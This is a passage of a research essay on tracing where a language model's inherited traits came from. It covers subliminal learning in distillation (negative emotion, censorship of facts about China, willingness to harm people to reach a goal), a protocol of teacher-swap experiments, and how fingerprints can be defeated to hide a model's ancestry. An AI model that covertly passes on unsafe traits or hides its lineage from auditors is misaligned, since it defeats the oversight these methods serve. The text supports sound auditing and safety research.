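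Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 to a Qwen student even after a filter had removed every answer with a trace of it. A stricter filter, which removed about twice as many answers, lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. A control student trained on a Llama teacher's answers scored lower than both Gemma-taught students. Here the trait did depend on the teacher, so the Gemini result may not hold for other pipelines. Conmy also removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, and the student's score stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that the student showed the trait because it had learned to identify itself as Gemma.

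The third trait was denying facts about China. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of sensitive questions. A classifier found only four China-related examples among the 20,000 used for training and removed them. A small Llama student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. The untrained base model is a poor control, though, because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions like an assistant.

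A further experiment largely resolves that objection. Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered the added prompts, but only about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 answered them. Here too, adding good answers on the relevant topic worked after deletion had failed.

This contrasts with the earlier case in which DeepSeek's censorship did not reach students trained on its financial reasoning. The two studies used different teachers, students, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the difference. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the DeepSeek study did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. Training the same student on DeepSeek's answers to general prompts would show whether the narrow subject matter had prevented the transfer.

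### Different starting weights and subliminal learning

Google DeepMind's team counted its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started from different weights. Conmy chose students from other model families to largely rule it out. This reasoning comes from the first announcement of subliminal learning, on Anthropic's alignment blog, which reported that the effect occurs only between models with the same base.

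That claim also had a plausible mechanism. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict number sequences written by a copy of itself with that trait. But adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting sequences written by Qwen with the trait. If each model encodes a trait in its own way, one model's numbers should carry little information about the trait to a different model.

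The cross-model results described earlier show that this rule is only a tendency. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student, which had never named them before training, did so in a few percent. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, related pairs had no consistent advantage.

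Ordinary answers can also carry a trait between model families without a reader noticing. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, that differed in how readily they accepted harm to people in order to reach a goal. In a test of such choices, one avoided harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only those that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. None of the training data involved harmful requests or refusals.

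Students of the two teachers still made different choices. Granite students, from an unrelated family, avoided harm in 28% of cases with one teacher and 52% with the other. Much of this gap came from divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "hold". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 23 points to 10, while leaving out as many random tokens did not reduce it. The effect was weaker with two Mistral teachers, whose Granite students hardly differed.

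Different starting weights therefore make subliminal learning less likely but don't rule it out. The two Gemini models also come from the same developer and may share much of their pretraining data, which could make transfer easier.

Google DeepMind's own experiments provide better evidence, at least for date confusion. If the trait passed through faint statistical traces in all of Gemini's answers, the 734 date prompts should have had no more effect than 734 random ones, but they had much more. This suggests that the content of those answers was a major route. However, date confusion survived after the team deleted those answers, so traces elsewhere in the data could also contribute. For blackmail, almost any set of Gemini's answers had an effect, so subliminal learning through such traces remains plausible.

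### A protocol for attributing a trait

The insurer can combine the tree and the exchange experiments as follows. It can do the first step alone and start on the second, but it needs the vendor's data and settings for the training runs.

1. **Define the trait.** Fix the questions, the counting rule and the threshold before testing anything. Include a few broader or neighboring traits, such as favoring well-known brands in general.
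2. **Test every surviving ancestor.** Use the same questions for the base, intermediate checkpoints, siblings and suspected teachers, under the system prompts from their training. Place the gain on the tree, and list all the histories that fit about equally well.
3. **Train control students.** Start from the same weights as the suspect step and use the vendor's settings, but take the answers from a model that lacks the trait.
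4. **Exchange one source at a time.** Change the base, the prompts or the answers, and keep the other two fixed. For suspicious groups of answers, compare exchanging them with deleting them, and with exchanging an equal number of random answers.
5. **Repeat every version with several random seeds.** Report the result of each run as well as the average.

The starting weights in step 3 should be the exact checkpoint the vendor used. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to pick one up develop at different times in pretraining. Teachers made from one early Pythia checkpoint had more influence on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself. Testing with an older or newer version of the declared base could therefore make a real source look harmless.

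Keeping the prompts fixed in step 4 is hard because filtering the answers also changes which prompts remain. In one study of AI agents, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teachers' outputs and almost none of the controls'. Out of 60 prompts, as few as 22 still had an answer from the biased teacher, while the controls kept all 60. Any difference between the students could then have come from the prompts. To avoid this, Tang and Yen kept only prompts for which every teacher had a usable answer.

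The replacement answers should be new, since paraphrasing the old ones may not remove the trait. When Tang and Yen had other models reword their teachers' answers, the students of the two teachers still differed in every pairing. The rewording also introduced new influences. After training on the unmodified Qwen3-32B's answers, a Qwen student was 15 points less likely to avoid harm if Ministral had reworded them and 19 points more likely if Granite had. Any model that writes replacement answers also adds its own influence, so the examiner should use at least two and check that the results agree.

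If the vendor used on-policy distillation, the teacher wrote no answers to replace, so the examiner has to swap the model that scored the student's text. Tang and Yen also did this, and their Granite students avoided harm in 33% of cases with one scoring teacher and 43% with the other.

For step 5, the number of training runs matters more than the number of test questions, because all of one student's answers are affected by the same random variation in its training. Suppose every student trained on the suspected teacher's answers names the repair chain more often than every student trained on the replacements. This would happen by chance one time in 20 with three students in each group, and one time in 252 with five. For the experiment on negative emotion, Conmy paid about $3 to generate 20,000 answers and $30 to train a student on them, so ten students for one exchange would cost a few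 hundred dollars at that scale.

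## What cannot be reconstructed

Attribution experiments need the checkpoint, prompts and answers the vendor used. If the vendor has deleted them, the insurer has to infer the past from the models that remain, and no method can recover all of it. Each training step can erase evidence, and models with separate origins can come to resemble each other. Some ancestors are also missing because nobody released them or somebody hid them.

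### How a trait's history fades

Suppose each training step reverses a two-state feature, such as favoring a repair chain or not, with probability e. If the two states are +1 and −1, a step multiplies the state by −1 with probability e and leaves it alone otherwise, so on average it multiplies the state by (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. After k independent steps, the correlation between ancestor and descendant is

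(1 − 2e)^k

With e = 0.05 and k = 10, this is about 0.35. Someone who guesses the ancestor's state from the descendant's will be right about 67% of the time ((1 + 0.35) / 2), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Measuring more features helps show that the models are related. With 100 independent features of this kind, ancestor and descendant would agree on about 67 instead of the 50 expected by chance, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. But the guess about the repair chain would still be right only 67% of the time, because the other 99 features carry no information about it.

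More descendants can help with that guess. If every model has b children, generation k has b^k models, each with a correlation of (1 − 2e)^k with the root. When an investigator adds up their states, the part that reflects the root grows as b^k(1 − 2e)^k. The random variation would grow as the square root of b^k if the descendants were independent. The squared ratio of the two is

[b(1 − 2e)²]^k

which shrinks toward zero with depth if b(1 − 2e)² is below 1. Descendants are not independent, since they share much of their history, but Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, proved that the dividing line is the same. Above it, some information about the root survives at any depth. Below it, even the best method ends up guessing. For b = 2, the line is at e = 0.146.

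The paper's formulas give these limits for two children per model:

| Chance of reversal per step | 2(1 − 2e)² | Correct guesses from one descendant after 10 steps | Correct guesses from the whole latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.62 | 67% | At least 88% at any depth |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 50.3% | At most 60% after 10 steps and 52% after 20 |

Real lineages are rarely so regular. In the Granite tree described earlier, sixteen of the base's eighteen children had no descendants. Those sixteen are one step from the base, so they are much better evidence about it than models ten steps away. An investigator who can't test an ancestor should therefore look for its closest surviving relatives before collecting distant ones.

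### How much data a deep tree needs

The same threshold affects how many features an investigator needs to reconstruct the tree itself. *Phase Transitions in Phylogeny* (Mossel, 2004) studies balanced trees, in which every surviving copy is equally far from the root. If 2(1 − 2e)² is above 1, the number of features needed grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 100 copies to 10,000 at most about doubles it. Below the threshold, the number needed for some trees grows as a power of the number of copies. At e = 0.20 that power is about 0.47, so for very large trees, having 100 times as many copies means needing about nine times as many features.

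The difference comes from the lost copies inside the tree. Above the threshold, an investigator can estimate their states from their descendants, then use these estimates to work out the next level up. Below the threshold, the estimates get worse at each level, so the investigator has to infer the deepest branches from very weak correlations between distant copies. *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* (Mossel, Roch and Sly, 2010) proved that rapid change causes a similar difficulty in more general models, including ones with more than two states.

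### Why models may not fit these assumptions

The calculations assume that features change independently, at a steady rate, and equally often in both directions. Language models can violate all three assumptions. One training run can change many related answers together. The rate can also vary, as it did for the owl preference described earlier, which lost a smaller share of its internal strength at each later generation.

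An ancestor's leaning can be easier to reconstruct when training changes it more readily in one direction than the other. Suppose each training step removes a leaning with probability 0.20 but never creates it. A single line of descent then keeps the leaning for ten steps 11% of the time. But if every model has two children, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the latest descendants still has it, however deep the tree, and finding one would show that the ancestor had it too. This advantage disappears if models can also pick up the leaning independently. If they gained and lost it at the same rate, the latest descendants would reveal almost nothing about the ancestor.

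Some features also fade much more slowly than others. Li and colleagues traced certain token preferences to a model's random starting weights. These preferences leave a mark that can survive long training, although its initial strength varies. In an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the most common token made up as much as 10.2% of predictions, compared with at most 0.09% in a small Llama-style model.

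An investigator who has only a model's text loses further information, because many different weights can produce the same answer. Shao, Chen and colleagues (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) try to recover some of it by replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measuring how the answer changes. They prove that, for a single simplified network unit, this sensitivity carries more than four times as much information about the weight as the output does, but the proof relies on an approximation and doesn't cover a whole language model. Their method outperformed earlier text-only fingerprints on a standard benchmark.

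### Agreement without common descent

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
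| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models will share more mistakes than random choice predicts. An investigator who used random choice as the baseline would badly overestimate the evidence for descent. On HELM, when two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. If unrelated models did so 33% of the time, as random choice among three wrong options predicts, each shared mistake would multiply the odds of a relationship by 0.97/0.33, or about 2.9, and ten independent ones would multiply them by over 40,000. With the observed average of 60% as the baseline instead, ten would multiply the odds by only about 120.

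Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Common descent could explain this agreement, but so could a mistake in the leaderboard's data, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

More accurate models also agree more on their mistakes. On HELM, two models agreed 2.2 percentage points more if they shared a developer, and about 13.5 points more if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, less than sharing a developer (6.6) or an architecture (7.6).

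*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favor and how strongly. The study compared only models from different developers, to rule out distillation and continued training as explanations. That excludes descent within a company, but one company's model may still have learned from another's.

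Two studies compared models from the same family with models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) scored the answers of 15 commercial and open models.

| Test | Error correlation within families | Error correlation across families |
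|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A family name does not guarantee shared weights, since developers often pretrain the models in a series separately. Comparisons of error similarity within and between families may therefore understate the effect of shared descent. Still, correlated errors alone are weak evidence of descent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), for example, a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

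Some mistakes are common to nearly every model. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answers, but a lineage test should still exclude questions that every model fails.

Unrelated new models may also look related if the controls are older. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences 18 models picked out of texts. Two models from 2024 had an average agreement score of 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. The insurer should therefore set its threshold using unrelated models of about the same age and ability as the vendor's.

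### Shared data and shared teachers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Shared web data, the explanation it proposes, is one likely cause, and similar fine-tuning is another possible one. But the paper's measure exaggerates the resemblance, because it subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data.

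*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining matters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama base model on general instructions plus 30 metaphors that did not mention time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model favored a river. It still did after they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, with rivers appearing in 48% of its answers. By contrast, across five topics, adding one example of the model's existing favorite metaphor raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify such preferences but not introduce them. Their results show that this depends on the amount of data, since five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor were enough to teach it to the model.

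This is a problem for the rule about shared innovations. Two separately pretrained bases could have the same hidden preference, and ordinary fine-tuning could bring it out in both. The fine-tuned models would then share an answer that neither base usually gave, and the shared answer would look like a change inherited from a later common ancestor.

Some evidence of convergence depends on how researchers measure it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) reexamined a claim that models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold, simply because they responded to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after the researchers allowed for this.

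Models that learned from the same teacher can appear to share an ancestor. If two vendors fine-tune different base models on answers from the same popular chatbot, both products may pick up its unusual mistakes, and a tree built from their answers would group them together although they share no weights. This can happen even if neither vendor queried the chatbot, because its answers also circulate online. Investigators can rule out a common base by comparing weights, and they can test for the chatbot's influence. But if the chatbot's answers are all over the web, a positive result may not show how they reached the training data.

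### When an ancestor is missing

Suppose two of the vendor's models, M1 and M2, favor the repair chain, but their public base B does not. At least two histories fit:

```
History 1                    History 2

B   no                       B   no
└── X   yes (deleted)        ├── M1   yes, trained on T's answers
    ├── M1   yes             └── M2   yes, trained on T's answers
    └── M2   yes
                             T   yes (unreleased teacher)
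```

Suppose two models, M1 and M2, share a leaning. They could have inherited it from a deleted checkpoint, X, or learned it separately from the answers of an unreleased teacher, T. Either history could also explain other unusual answers they share, so without X or T, more questions to M1 and M2 may confirm that the resemblance is real without showing where it came from. The vendor would have to stop using everything made from X in the first case, but replace T's answers in the second.

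Weights can sometimes show whether M1 and M2 were both trained from X, which was itself trained from B, or were trained separately from B. Suppose the training that made X moved the weights one unit from B, and later training moved M1 and M2 one unit each from X in unrelated directions. Their total changes from B would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If they had been trained separately from B, the similarity would usually be near zero, although learning from the same teacher could raise it. A value of 0.5 would favor descent from X, but a value of 0.1 might fit either history.

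Large family trees can have many such ties. For the 54 manuscripts of the passion of St. Donatus, Jurczak found at least 200 equally supported trees before stopping the search. An investigator facing a tie should report the branches that all the best trees share and leave the others undecided.

A search also needs to allow for a parent that is not on the list. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a system for image generators that treats a model close to a registered base as a possible descendant. If a model is far from every base, the system starts a new branch instead of assigning it to the nearest known family. But the system assumes that all the images in a sample come from one generator. When two of the eight images in a set came from another, its false-alarm rate rose to about 26%. A vendor that sends some questions to a second model could cause similar errors in a text-based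 test.

Published error rates are also weak evidence of how well tracing works on poorly documented lineages. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool checks uploaders' declarations, so they could not use those declarations as the correct answers when testing it. They instead used 15 models whose parents the developers had documented elsewhere. Such models may be easier to trace than ones whose developers kept poor records or had something to hide.

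### When someone hides an ancestor

A determined developer can weaken many fingerprints. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports nearly perfect success in defeating most of the methods it examined, with little loss of the model's usefulness. Against such a developer, these tests would miss almost every relationship. The evaluation predates the Stemma test, so it doesn't measure how well that test would hold up.

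Two models can be hard to tell apart even without deliberate evasion. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a fingerprint picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time. Two models gave identical outputs on 37.5% of the fingerprint's questions, although one was 4.5 times as large as the other. Ordinary quality tests did not reveal the change when Qwen3-8B was replaced with the older Qwen2.5-7B, as the acceptance rate stayed at 100%.

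A leaning may also come from outside the model. A vendor can change the system prompt, the documents the model retrieves or the software that edits its answers, and fingerprinting the model will not detect these changes. The insurer should ask for the whole deployed configuration before attributing the leaning to an ancestor model.

A developer may also falsely claim that its model descends from another, for example to benefit from a respected model's reputation. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests its method on such claims as well as on concealed ancestry. A general test of relatedness is not enough to verify a claimed parent, because a sibling of that parent could also pass.

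Private questions and access to the weights make concealment harder, but a positive result is still not proof. *RedAct* (2026), which uses hidden markers to detect copied agent skills, treats a detection as evidence of reuse, "not as cryptographic proof of ownership".

### What signed records and checkpoints would add

A developer could avoid much of this inference by recording each training step as it happens. The record would list digests of the starting weights, data, code, settings, and finished weights. A digest is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. The developer would sign each entry with a private cryptographic key and deposit it with a third party that dates it.

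Such a record would show the direction of descent and that a deleted checkpoint such as X had existed. It could also name an unreleased teacher such as T. The vendor could deposit the digests without revealing its data. Comparing digests can also reveal a substitution that the model's answers do not. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, a separate identity check rejected every altered deployment, including one whose outputs all matched the original's.

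A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. A vendor could sign a record that leaves out a teacher model. Saved checkpoints and data make the record easier to check, because an examiner can restart training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next. Small differences in computer arithmetic may prevent an exact match, so the examiner needs to repeat the recorded training several times to learn how much variation to expect. A small amount of undisclosed data could still go unnoticed.

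Checkpoints also preserve behavior, which digests don't. With a checkpoint of X, the insurer could test directly whether X favored the repair chain instead of inferring it. *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* explains that good estimates of a tree's inner points make its deeper parts much easier to reconstruct. In the ten-step example, saving the model at step five would leave at most five steps between tested models, with a correlation of 0.59 instead of 0.35. Storage is a weak reason to delete checkpoints of this size. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so ten checkpoints would fit on an ordinary laptop drive.

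If the vendor used on-policy distillation, it should also keep the teacher's weights or the probabilities the teacher assigned. Even a complete record from the vendor won't show every chatbot whose answers were in the web pages used to train the public base model. Finding them would require records from the base model's developer, who may not know either.

The insurer can check the first entry in the vendor's record on its own by downloading the declared base model, computing its digest and comparing that digest with the entry. A mismatch may mean only that the vendor converted the file to another format, so the insurer should compare the weights before accusing the vendor of using a different base.
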